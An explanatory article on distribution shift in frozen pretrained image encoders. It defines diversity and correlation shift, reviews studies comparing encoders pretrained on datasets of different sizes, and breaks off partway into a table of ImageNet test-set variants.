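# Whether larger pretraining datasets reduce correlation shift and improve out-of-distribution transfer of frozen features

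## What frozen features, out-of-distribution accuracy and correlation shift are

Developers build many image and text classifiers in two stages. They first pretrain a neural network on a large general-purpose dataset, then adapt it to a particular job, called the downstream task, for which they usually have far fewer labelled examples. The part they carry over is the encoder, a network that turns an input such as a photograph into a vector of numbers, called its features. If they leave the encoder's weights unchanged in the second stage and train only a small classifier on top, the features are called frozen.

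Classifiers of every kind tend to lose accuracy on data unlike their training data. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, MIT machine-learning researcher Olawale Salaudeen said that people who study transfer to unseen data tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. This section defines the terms needed to test that assumption on frozen features.

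### Pretraining and adaptation

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to sort photographs into animals and vehicles. In her training photographs, most animals are in forests or on grass, and most vehicles are on snow or beaches. She later uses the classifier on photographs of dogs on beaches and cars on lawns. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

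Her encoder could have been pretrained in any of several ways. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict human-assigned labels, such as those for the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, the standard benchmark of object photographs. Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels because the training task comes from the images themselves. One method hides most of an image and trains the network to reconstruct it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore and Exploit the Diverse Knowledge in Model Zoo for Domain Generalization*, point out that self-supervised methods tend to preserve information in the raw input, including parts specific to one setting, which for the animal photographs would include the grass.

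Image-text pretraining trains a network on images paired with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into vectors. For each batch of N pairs, training moves the vectors of the N true pairs closer together and the vectors of the N² − N false pairings further apart. CLIP's pretraining dataset size is the number of distinct pairs, 400 million. Training passed over them 32 times, so the network processed about 12.8 billion pairs, but these repeats don't increase the dataset size.

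The developer can adapt an encoder in several ways. A linear probe is a linear classifier on frozen features. It computes one weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Full fine-tuning continues training all the encoder's weights on the downstream photographs, which can make the features worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports cases where full fine-tuning does worse than a linear probe under large shifts. Zero-shot use, which CLIP allows, involves no downstream training. The developer writes out the class names, the text encoder turns them into vectors, and each photograph is assigned to the class whose vector is nearest to its own.

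A probe can still rely on the grass when the encoder is frozen. If some of the features encode the background, the probe can learn to put weight on them, because grass helps predict the label in the training photographs described above. A zero-shot classifier isn't trained on those photographs, so it can't learn the correlation from them, though Radford and colleagues caution that it can still exploit a spurious correlation that the pretraining and test data share. Results for one kind of adaptation therefore may not hold for another.

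### The accuracy gap and effective robustness

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the downstream training data, which here means more animals on grass and vehicles on snow. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution. The accuracy gap is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy.

With a pretrained encoder, "in-distribution" could refer to the pretraining data or to the task-specific training data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) uses it for the task-specific data, even when the encoder has been trained on much else, and this is the usual convention. A photograph of a dog on a beach can therefore be out-of-distribution for the probe even if the encoder's pretraining data contained thousands of similar photographs.

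A model's out-of-distribution accuracy can improve without narrowing the gap between it and the model's in-distribution accuracy. In the invented numbers below, the baseline is a family of ordinary models. Those with 80% accuracy in distribution have 60% out of distribution, those with 90% have 70%, and those with 96% have 79%.

| Probe | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Accuracy gap | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
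|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 60% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 70% | 0 |
| C | 96% | 79% | 17 points | 79% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 70% | +6 points |

Probe B is ten points more accurate than probe A on the unusual backgrounds, but its accuracy drops just as much when the backgrounds change. It is therefore a better classifier on both kinds of background. Probe C has a smaller drop, but so does any baseline model that reaches 96% accuracy. Only probe D is more accurate on the unusual backgrounds than expected from its accuracy on the usual ones.

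That surplus is effective robustness, a measure from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. For a model $f$ they define it as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is the baseline: the shifted accuracy that ordinary models reach at a given standard accuracy. Their own illustration compares a model that scores 0.80 and 0.75 on the two sets with one that scores 0.90 and 0.76. The second model wins on the shifted data by a hair, but it has lost fourteen points where the first lost five. Taori and colleagues pair the measure with relative robustness, the plain change in shifted accuracy that an intervention brings. If B is A with a larger pretraining dataset, the larger dataset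 has brought ten points of relative robustness and no effective robustness. The measure depends on the choice of baseline family, so two studies with different baselines can assign different values to the same encoder.

### The linear trend, and what it can hide

Effective robustness is useful only if ordinary models follow a predictable baseline, and on many tests they do. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and fitted a straight line to the 78 with standard training, after a transformation that stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. On ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to re-create the ImageNet test set by the original procedure, the line accounted for nearly all the variation between models ($r^2$ = 1.00). On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied scenes, $r^2$ was 0.95. Models with far more training data were sometimes slightly above the line, but not reliably,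 and one that had used 300 million images was slightly below it. Developers had trained or fine-tuned most of these models on ImageNet instead of fitting probes to frozen features, and the models differed in architecture as well as data.

Miller and colleagues extended the finding to more than 3,000 trained models and to satellite images and wildlife photographs. Training on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the downstream data moved models along the line. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned stayed on the line for small photographs of objects and for satellite images, but followed a different line for wildlife photographs from camera traps. There was no line on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides in which the test hospital is absent from training. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

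CLIP's robustness depended heavily on how it was adapted, even with the same encoder and pretraining data. Zero-shot CLIP was well above the ImageNet line and shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted datasets by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues then used the ImageNet training set to fit a linear classifier to the same frozen features. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy over seven shifted datasets fell slightly, and nearly all the effective robustness disappeared.

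The models in these studies are now several generations old, and newer work has changed how researchers interpret the trend. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that the trend can result from pooling dissimilar test images. Many researchers had taken it as a sign that spurious features rarely do harm in practice, since a model that relied on them should gain accuracy in distribution and lose it elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues trained thousands of models, some from scratch and some from pretrained weights, and searched each test set for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. On Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.89 over all images from the unseen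 location, but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. The images left out of the subset looked like the training data, such as bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, while the subset included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots. On chest X-rays, the subset with a negative correlation covered 77% of the test set.

A search for negative correlations tends to find some, so the correlation was measured on models that had not been used in the search. Neither random subsets nor the most often misclassified images gave the same result. The size of the subset varied a good deal. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it was only 6%.

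Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test that can detect reliance on spurious features should not show a strong positive trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. If they are right, a rise in accuracy on the popular benchmarks is weak evidence that an encoder's features have stopped the classifier from relying on the background.

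### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Unusual photographs can differ from the training data in two ways. They may show backgrounds that never appeared in training, such as a desert, or familiar backgrounds paired with the opposite labels. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the first diversity shift and the second correlation shift, and gives a formula for each.

They start from a simple causal picture. Some features of an image determine its label, such as the shape of the object, and relate to the label in the same way everywhere. The remaining features, such as the background, do not determine the label. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be a value of these remaining features, let $p$ be the probability function of the training data, and let $q$ be that of the test data. The values of $\mathbf{z}$ fall into two sets: $\mathcal{S}$ holds those that occur in only one of the two datasets,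 so that $p(\mathbf{z})\,q(\mathbf{z}) = 0$, and $\mathcal{T}$ holds those that occur in both. Diversity shift is the share of the data that falls in $\mathcal{S}$, averaged over the two datasets:

$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{p(\mathcal{S}) + q(\mathcal{S})}{2},$$

where $p(\mathcal{S})$ is the share of training examples whose feature value lies in $\mathcal{S}$, and $q(\mathcal{S})$ is the same share of the test data. Correlation shift concerns the values in $\mathcal{T}$. For each of them, the change in the labels that go with it is

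$$\delta(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |p(y\mid\mathbf{z}) - q(y\mid\mathbf{z})|.$$

The sum runs over all labels $y$. The term $p(y\mid\mathbf{z})$ is the probability of label $y$ among training examples with feature value $\mathbf{z}$, and $q(y\mid\mathbf{z})$ is the same for the test data. Correlation shift is the weighted total of these changes:

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \int_{\mathcal{T}} \delta(\mathbf{z})\,\sqrt{p(\mathbf{z})\,q(\mathbf{z})}\,d\mathbf{z}.$$ The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either dataset. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The definitions assume no label shift, meaning that each label is equally common in both datasets; where it is not, reweighting the examples can restore the balance.

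Ye and colleagues built a test for correlation shift using photographs of animals and vehicles from NICO, a collection sorted by context. In one of their training sets, 800 of the 820 photographs taken in a forest or on grass show animals, compared with 20 of 200 in the test set. A classifier that used only the background would get 97.6% of that training set right and 10% of the test set.

If $\mathbf{z}$ is just the background, diversity shift between those two sets is 0, because all four backgrounds occur in both. Each background makes up a quarter of both sets, so the square root is 0.25 for each. The probability of "animal" changes by about 0.876 for each background, as does the probability of "vehicle". Correlation shift is therefore ½ × 4 × 0.25 × (0.876 + 0.876), or about 0.88. If 30% of the test photographs had shown a desert that was absent from training, diversity shift would have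 been 0.15.

Real datasets do not include $\mathbf{z}$, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to distinguish training data from test data, took eight features from it, and used them to estimate the probabilities.

| Dataset | What differs between training and test data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, real photographs | 0.17 | 0.00 |
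| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Style of image | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between a digit and its colour | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between hair colour and gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between object and background | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A re-creation of the ImageNet test set | 0.01 | 0.49 |

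The estimates are rough. The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1, with an error of ±0.80. NICO's 0.24 is far below the 0.88 that the background alone gives for one training set, presumably because eight learned features capture the background imperfectly. The broad division between the upper five datasets and the lower four is more trustworthy than any single figure. ImageNet-V2 is unusual because it has one of the largest measured correlation shifts but a nearly perfect linear trend, so a high score does not mean that better models do worse on the shifted data.

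The scores in the table describe datasets. Chen and colleagues apply the same two ideas to encoders by letting $\mathbf{z}$ be the encoder's own features, so one dataset can show different shifts through different encoders. They also explain that correlation shift leads directly to an accuracy gap, because a rule that was right in training becomes wrong when the same feature value goes with different labels in the new domain. If the feature value is new, accuracy depends on how the classifier extrapolates, which is hard to judge from in-distribution data.

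### Two questions to keep apart

Whether more pretraining data raises the out-of-distribution accuracy of a classifier on frozen features is a separate question from whether any gain comes from reduced correlation shift. Accuracy could rise for other reasons. A larger dataset might yield an encoder that recognises animals better against any background, like probe B, or one that handles deserts and sketches better, while the probe still relies on the grass.

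Low correlation shift does not by itself make features useful. If an encoder gave every photograph the same features and there were no label shift, each label would have the same probability given those features in both datasets, so correlation shift would be zero. But a probe trained on those features would be no more accurate than guessing.

An early experiment in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) hints that large pretrained encoders help more with diversity shift than with correlation shift. The paper reports linear probes on CLIP and on EVA, another large pretrained image encoder. On PACS and Office-Home, where diversity shift dominates, the probes were more accurate out of distribution than ResNet-50, a much smaller and older network, was in distribution. On Colored MNIST and a version of CelebA, where correlation shift dominates, the large encoders brought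 little improvement. They differed from ResNet-50 in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dataset size on either kind of shift.

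## Measurements of correlation shift in the features of published encoders

Chen and colleagues make the most direct claim that correlation shift falls as the pretraining dataset grows. It is one of four main findings from their measurements of both kinds of shift in the frozen features of 35 published encoders. A linear probe would use these same features, so the finding is more relevant to the question than most results on robustness. But it rests on a comparison of two encoders, which differ in more than the number of pretraining images.

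### Shift scores for an encoder

Chen and colleagues reuse the two dataset-level formulas, but $\mathbf{z}$ is now the whole output of an encoder $\phi$ for an image, and $p$ and $q$ describe any two domains, such as photographs and sketches. As before, $\mathcal{S}$ holds the feature values found in only one domain, $\mathcal{T}$ holds those found in both, and $\delta(\mathbf{z})$ is half the summed change in label probabilities at $\mathbf{z}$. The two scores are

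$$F_{\mathrm{div}}(\phi) = \frac{p(\mathcal{S}) + q(\mathcal{S})}{2},$$

$$F_{\mathrm{cor}}(\phi) = \int_{\mathcal{T}} \delta(\mathbf{z})\,\sqrt{p(\mathbf{z})\,q(\mathbf{z})}\,d\mathbf{z}.$$

Suppose an encoder gives 80% of the photographs in each of two domains the same feature value, and gives the other 20% values that occur in only one domain. Among the photographs with the shared value, 90% show animals in the first domain and 60% do in the second. The rest show vehicles. $F_{\mathrm{div}}$ is then (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The probability of "animal" changes by 0.3, as does the probability of "vehicle", so

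$$F_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.8} \times (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.24.$$

A probe trained in the first domain would classify photographs with the shared value as "animal". It would be correct for 90% of them in that domain and 60% in the second. Since these photographs make up 80% of the data, its overall accuracy would fall by 24 points, which equals $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$. The score is the same in both directions, but a probe trained in the second domain and used in the first would gain 24 points.

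### How Chen and colleagues estimate the scores

Real features are vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and two images almost never have exactly the same vector. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the overlap and the label probabilities in four steps:

1. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each domain, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The distance of an image from a domain is $(\mathbf{z}-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{z}-\mu)$.
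2. For each domain they choose a cutoff distance that only 1% of its own validation images exceed. An image from the other domain that lies beyond the cutoff counts as non-overlapping. $F_{\mathrm{div}}$ is the share of such images, averaged over the two domains.
3. In each domain they fit a linear model that predicts the label from the features, and rescale its outputs into probabilities.
4. They calibrate these probabilities. They sort the outputs for a label into bins, and replace each output with the actual frequency of that label among the domain's overlapping images in the same bin. For every overlapping image they then compare the two domains' probabilities, and they add up the differences to get $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$.

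The fourth step departs from the definition, which weights each feature value by the geometric mean of its two densities, $\sqrt{pq}$. The estimate weights every image equally, which amounts to using the arithmetic mean, $(p+q)/2$, if the domains are equally large. Suppose one shared feature value covers 90% of the first domain and 10% of the second, another covers the reverse, and both have the same change from 0.9 to 0.6. The geometric weights are then 0.3 each and give an $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ of 0.18, while the arithmetic weights are 0.5 each and give 0.30. Published scores can therefore be well above what the formula would give.

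The scores are also rough because PACS has only about 2,500 images per domain. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so the covariance matrix is estimated from barely more examples than dimensions. The matrix is estimated more precisely for encoders with shorter feature vectors, such as CLIP's vision transformer with 512 features, which makes comparisons between architectures less reliable.

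The estimate may also pick up differences in how common each label is. If one camera trap photographs more coyotes than another, the probability of "coyote" for a given feature value can change even if coyotes look the same at both. Ye and colleagues balanced the labels before measuring their datasets, but Chen and colleagues' procedure has no such step. Ye and colleagues also compared two samples from the same distribution and got 0.00 on both scores, the correct result. Chen and colleagues report no equivalent check, so it is unclear how high $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ would be from estimation noise alone.

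### The pair of encoders behind the claim

The 35 encoders come from *ZooD* (Dong, Muhammad and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to choose among pretrained models. Twelve differ in architecture but all had supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class ImageNet set. Ten are ResNet-50 networks pretrained on the same images by other methods, mostly self-supervised. The other thirteen were pretrained on larger datasets, from ImageNet-22K (about 14 million images) to about a billion Instagram images.

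Chen and colleagues scored all 35 encoders on five datasets from DomainBed, a standard test suite in which a classifier trains on several domains and is tested on another. An encoder's score on a dataset is the average over all pairs of domains.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Four photograph collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 |
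| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, real photographs |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | Four camera-trap locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches |

To examine the effect of dataset size, they compared two versions of Swin-B, an image transformer, one pretrained on ImageNet-1K and the other on both ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-22K. They report that correlation shift decreased significantly with the larger data, but plot the scores without giving the numbers, so the size of the decrease is hard to state.

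The two encoders are a fairly good comparison in some respects, because they have the same architecture, type of training (supervised) and feature vector length. But ImageNet-22K has about 22 times as many classes as ImageNet-1K, as well as about 11 times as many images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the decrease may come from the harder classification task. If so, adding more images of the same 1,000 classes might not reduce correlation shift at all.

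The collection also includes ResNet-50 networks pretrained on about 1.3 million, 100 million and 1 billion images. Chen and colleagues scored these too, but did not use them in the comparison of dataset sizes.

### Scores of other encoders in the same study

Chen and colleagues do give numbers for the three encoders they combined on each dataset. One ranked highest by the method of Dong and colleagues, and the other two had an extreme diversity or correlation shift. In the table below, "label change" is $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ divided by $1 - F_{\mathrm{div}}$, which is roughly the average change in label probabilities among the images that overlap. Accuracy is that of a linear classifier on the frozen features, tested on a domain absent from its training data.

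| Dataset | Encoder | Pretraining images | $F_{\mathrm{div}}$ | $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ | Label change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | CLIP ViT-B | 400 million | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 96.0% |
| PACS | ResNet-50, semi-supervised | 100 million | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 75.7% |
| PACS | BEiT-B | 14 million | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 47.1% |
| VLCS | CLIP ViT-B | 400 million | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 79.5% |
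| VLCS | ResNet-50, InsDis | 1.3 million | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 65.6% |
| VLCS | BEiT-B | 14 million | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 68.4% |
| Office-Home | Swin-B | 14 million | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 84.6% |
| Office-Home | ResNet-50, InsDis | 1.3 million | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 22.7% |
| Office-Home | ResNet-50, DeepCluster | 1.3 million | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 61.0% |
| Terra Incognita | Swin-B | 14 million | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 37.3% |
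| Terra Incognita | ResNet-50, PIRL | 1.3 million | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 18.4% |
| Terra Incognita | Inception v3 | 1.3 million | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 23.8% |
| DomainNet | ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 48.2% |
| DomainNet | ResNet-50, semi-weakly supervised | 1 billion | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 46.3% |
| DomainNet | ViT-B | 14 million | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 34.1% |

On DomainNet, correlation shift does not simply fall as the pretraining dataset grows. The two encoders pretrained with a billion images have nearly twice the correlation shift of ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-22K, though they are also much more accurate. The results on PACS and Office-Home fit this idea better, since the encoders with more pretraining images have lower correlation shift. On PACS, it is 0.05 for CLIP and 0.38 for BEiT, which learned by predicting hidden parts of images.

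None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dataset size. The DomainNet encoders differ in architecture, and CLIP and BEiT differ in training objective as well as data. Either difference can affect correlation shift a good deal. Inception v3 and the self-supervised PIRL network were both pretrained on ImageNet-1K, but their correlation shifts on Terra Incognita are 0.47 and 0.05. Chen and colleagues found that ResNet-152 generally has less correlation shift than the shallower ResNet-50 with the same pretraining data. The choice of encoders adds bias, because the table compares a top-ranked encoder with two that are extreme in some way. The table is enough to show that a larger dataset does not guarantee less correlation shift, but not how strongly dataset size and correlation shift are related across all 35 encoders.

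The scores also differ from the dataset-level estimates of Ye and colleagues, who estimated no correlation shift for Office-Home or Terra Incognita, whereas some encoders score around 0.5 on them. Some difference is expected, because Ye and colleagues trained their features to tell the domains apart, while these encoders were trained for other purposes. Label imbalance and estimation noise may also contribute.

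### Low correlation shift with poor accuracy

The PIRL network has the joint lowest correlation shift in the table and the lowest accuracy, 18.4%. Its correlation shift is low because its diversity shift is high. With an $F_{\mathrm{div}}$ of 0.89, only about 11% of the images overlap, so $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ could not be much above 0.11 even if the labels of all overlapping images changed completely. Among the overlapping images, the label change is about 0.45, slightly more than for Swin-B, so PIRL's features are no more stable than Swin-B's.

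The 18.4% may partly reflect how the classifier was trained. Dong and colleagues also classified images by a vote among the 200 nearest training images in feature space. In a similar test, this method scored 30.1 on PIRL's features, which is still not high for a task with ten classes.

The relation between the scores and the accuracy gap becomes clearer if the gap is split into parts. Let $a_p(\mathbf{z})$ be the probe's accuracy on training-domain images with feature value $\mathbf{z}$, and let $a_q(\mathbf{z})$ be the same for the new domain. Then the gap is the sum of

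$$\text{non-overlap:}\quad \int_{\mathcal{S}} \left(p\,a_p - q\,a_q\right) d\mathbf{z},$$

$$\text{changed label dependence:}\quad \int_{\mathcal{T}} \frac{p+q}{2}\,(a_p - a_q)\,d\mathbf{z},$$

$$\text{changed density:}\quad \int_{\mathcal{T}} (p - q)\,\frac{a_p + a_q}{2}\,d\mathbf{z}.$$

In the worked example, suppose the probe correctly classifies 95% of the photographs whose feature values occur only in the training domain, and 50% of those whose values occur only in the new domain. Its accuracy falls from 91% to 58%. Of the 33 points lost, 24 come from the change in how labels depend on features, and 9 come from feature values that occur in only one domain. The change in density contributes nothing because the shared value is equally common in both domains.

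Neither score includes changed density, which can produce a large gap on its own. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of daylight photographs and 65% of night photographs at each of two camera traps, and the labels depend on the features in the same way at both. If 75% of the photographs are in daylight at the first trap and 25% at the second, accuracy falls from 87.5% to 72.5%, even though $F_{\mathrm{div}}$ and $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ would both be zero.

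With arithmetic weights, the loss from changed label dependence is at most $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$. A probe's accuracy at a given feature value is the probability of the one label it predicts there, and that probability cannot change by more than half the sum of the absolute changes over all labels. The bound fails with the geometric weights of the definition. In the example with 90% and 10%, the probe loses 30 points but the score is 0.18. The estimate is in this respect more useful than the formula it replaces. However, a larger pretraining dataset that lowers $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ lowers only the maximum loss from one of the three sources. The actual loss from that source could stay the same, and losses from the other two could grow.

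### Measuring the loss instead of the shift

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) estimate the parts of the gap directly in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They train a second classifier to tell whether an example comes from the training domain or the new one. Examples that this classifier cannot place with confidence are common to both domains. They then reweight each domain's data to resemble this shared population and compare the model's errors on the two reweighted sets. The difference is the loss from a change in how labels depend on the inputs. The rest of the gap comes from moving between the shared population and each full domain. The method works on raw inputs or on an encoder's features, and it needs no Gaussian fit.

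Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data where they knew why accuracy fell. A model that predicted employment without information on education was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with the same inputs to the model had different chances of employment in the two states. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to a change in how employment depended on those inputs. When Cai and colleagues added education to the data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An encoder that omits useful information could create correlation shift in the same way, and one that records more of it could reduce the shift.

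Another of their experiments shows that reducing diversity shift can increase correlation shift. They compared two networks that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward. One had standard training, and the other used DANN, a method that makes the features of the two periods hard to tell apart. DANN reduced the loss from feature values that were more common in one period, but it increased the loss from changed label dependence and did not improve overall accuracy on the later images. Both networks learned their features on the task itself, so the result is not evidence about frozen encoders, but it shows why a fall in one shift score is hard to interpret without the other.

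### Accuracy of the same encoders

Dong and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of all 35 encoders and tested them on unseen domains. They call this fine-tuning, but the encoders' weights stayed fixed. Their results allow more comparisons between encoders of the same architecture than Chen and colleagues made.

| Encoder and pretraining data | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
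|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, ImageNet-1K | 69.3% | 75.6% | 75.9% | 30.9% | 37.4% |
| Swin-B, with ImageNet-22K | 85.4% | 78.6% | 84.6% | 37.3% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 66.9% | 76.7% | 67.7% | 31.0% | 31.1% |
| ResNet-50, with 100 million photographs | 75.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| ResNet-50, with 1 billion images | 91.7% | 79.1% | 76.1% | 36.0% | 46.3% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP's 400 million pairs | 66.0% | 74.9% | 42.4% | 18.8% | 15.9% |

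Swin-B was more accurate on all five tests when pretrained on the larger dataset, with gains from 3 points on VLCS to 16 on PACS. The ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K plus other images also improved on every test as the number of images grew. This is good evidence that some larger datasets produce frozen features with higher out-of-distribution accuracy. However, the last ResNet-50 in the table was less accurate on all five tests than the one pretrained on ImageNet-1K alone, despite having about 300 times as many pretraining examples.

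The content of the extra data and how developers used it must therefore matter. For both the 100 million photographs and the billion images, a larger network labeled the extra images, and the final stage of training used ImageNet's own labels. The billion images also came from hashtags related to ImageNet's classes. CLIP learned from captions instead, and its version of ResNet-50 has a modified architecture. CLIP's ViT-B encoder, pretrained on the same pairs, reached 96.0% on PACS and 56.2% on DomainNet, the best results of all 35 encoders on those datasets, so CLIP's pretraining data is not the problem in itself.

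Without the matching in-distribution accuracies, these out-of-distribution accuracies cannot show whether the accuracy gap narrowed or whether effective robustness increased. Like probe B in the earlier example, the larger Swin-B could be more accurate in every domain but have just as large a drop between them.

The effect of freezing the encoder also varied across datasets. When Dong and colleagues fully fine-tuned their top-ranked encoder for each dataset, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 90.6% on PACS and from 84.6% to 83.4% on Office-Home. On Terra Incognita it rose from 37.3% to about 52.6%. They attribute this rise to the difficulty of the photographs, in which the background hides much of the animal.

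Their main aim was to predict these accuracies without training a classifier for every encoder. For each domain in turn, they fit a linear model on the other domains and compute

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}' \mid \Phi', \mathbf{y}, \Phi) + \lambda \log p(\Phi' \mid \Phi),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are the features and labels of the other domains, and $\Phi'$ and $\mathbf{y}'$ are those of the domain left out. The expression is higher if the linear model gives the correct labels a high probability and if the new features are typical of the old ones. The factor $\lambda$ puts the two parts on the same scale.

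The larger Swin-B had a higher score than the smaller one on every dataset, rising from 0.064 to 0.263 on PACS, for example. But the part of the expression that concerns labels depends on both how well the features separate the classes and how stable that separation is across domains, so a better encoder could raise it with no change in correlation shift. Chen and colleagues designed their scores partly to avoid this problem, by considering label changes only where features overlap.

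The combined score predicted accuracy well on some datasets and poorly on others. Dong and colleagues compared its ranking of the encoders with their ranking by accuracy using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.85 on Office-Home but only 0.40 on Terra Incognita.

### Whether the scores are useful in practice

Chen and colleagues tested their scores by using weak encoders to improve strong ones. They trained a classifier on an encoder with high correlation shift and used its errors as a guide to which training images break the misleading pattern. They then gave those images more weight when training a classifier on a strong encoder's features. Separately, they penalised this main classifier for predictions that depended on the features of an encoder with high diversity shift.

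With both steps, average accuracy over the five datasets was 73.1%, compared with 69.1% for the strong encoders alone. Some of this difference may come from the classifier, because Chen and colleagues also replaced the linear one with a small three-layer network. The results for individual datasets are more informative. Reweighting the images brought significant gains only on VLCS and Terra Incognita. It did little on PACS, where, as Chen and colleagues point out, the main encoder, CLIP, already had a correlation shift of only 0.05. This is what one would expect if the score does measure correlation shift. On Office-Home and DomainNet the main encoders had higher scores, 0.19 and 0.41, but reweighting still did little, perhaps because it works poorly with so many classes.

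### Later measurements

All 35 encoders date from 2022 or earlier, so these results describe older models. Later papers use parts of the same approach for other purposes. In *ShiftKD*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) use the two formulas to describe the datasets on which they train small networks to imitate large ones. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) measures differences between datasets in the mean and covariance of frozen features from the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model GPT-2. Its measures do not use labels, so they cannot detect correlation shift.

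*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) comes closer to the question. It studies tabular data in which the link between a person's recorded characteristics and an outcome changes from place to place. It turns each row into text, computes frozen features with a large language model, and trains a small neural network on them. Without any labelled data from the new place, this approach beat all methods that used the original columns in 85% of the settings for predicting income and 78% of those for predicting whether people had moved. Across all tests, though, it did not consistently beat the best decision-tree methods. The results show that frozen features from a large pretrained model can sometimes help when the link between inputs and labels changes. They do not show whether a larger pretraining dataset would have helped more, because all the features came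 from one language model.

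## Comparisons of published image encoders, frozen and fine-tuned

Published image encoders with larger pretraining datasets tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, both frozen and after full fine-tuning. On some tests their accuracy gap is also smaller. But these encoders usually also differ in model size and training method, and some of the largest gains appear without extra pretraining data. Full fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of two encoders, so results from fine-tuned models are a poor guide to how well frozen features transfer.

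### Variants of the ImageNet test set

Many comparisons of recent encoders train a linear probe on ImageNet and then test it on other images of the same classes. Five test sets are common.

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | A re-creation of the original test set | 1,000 |
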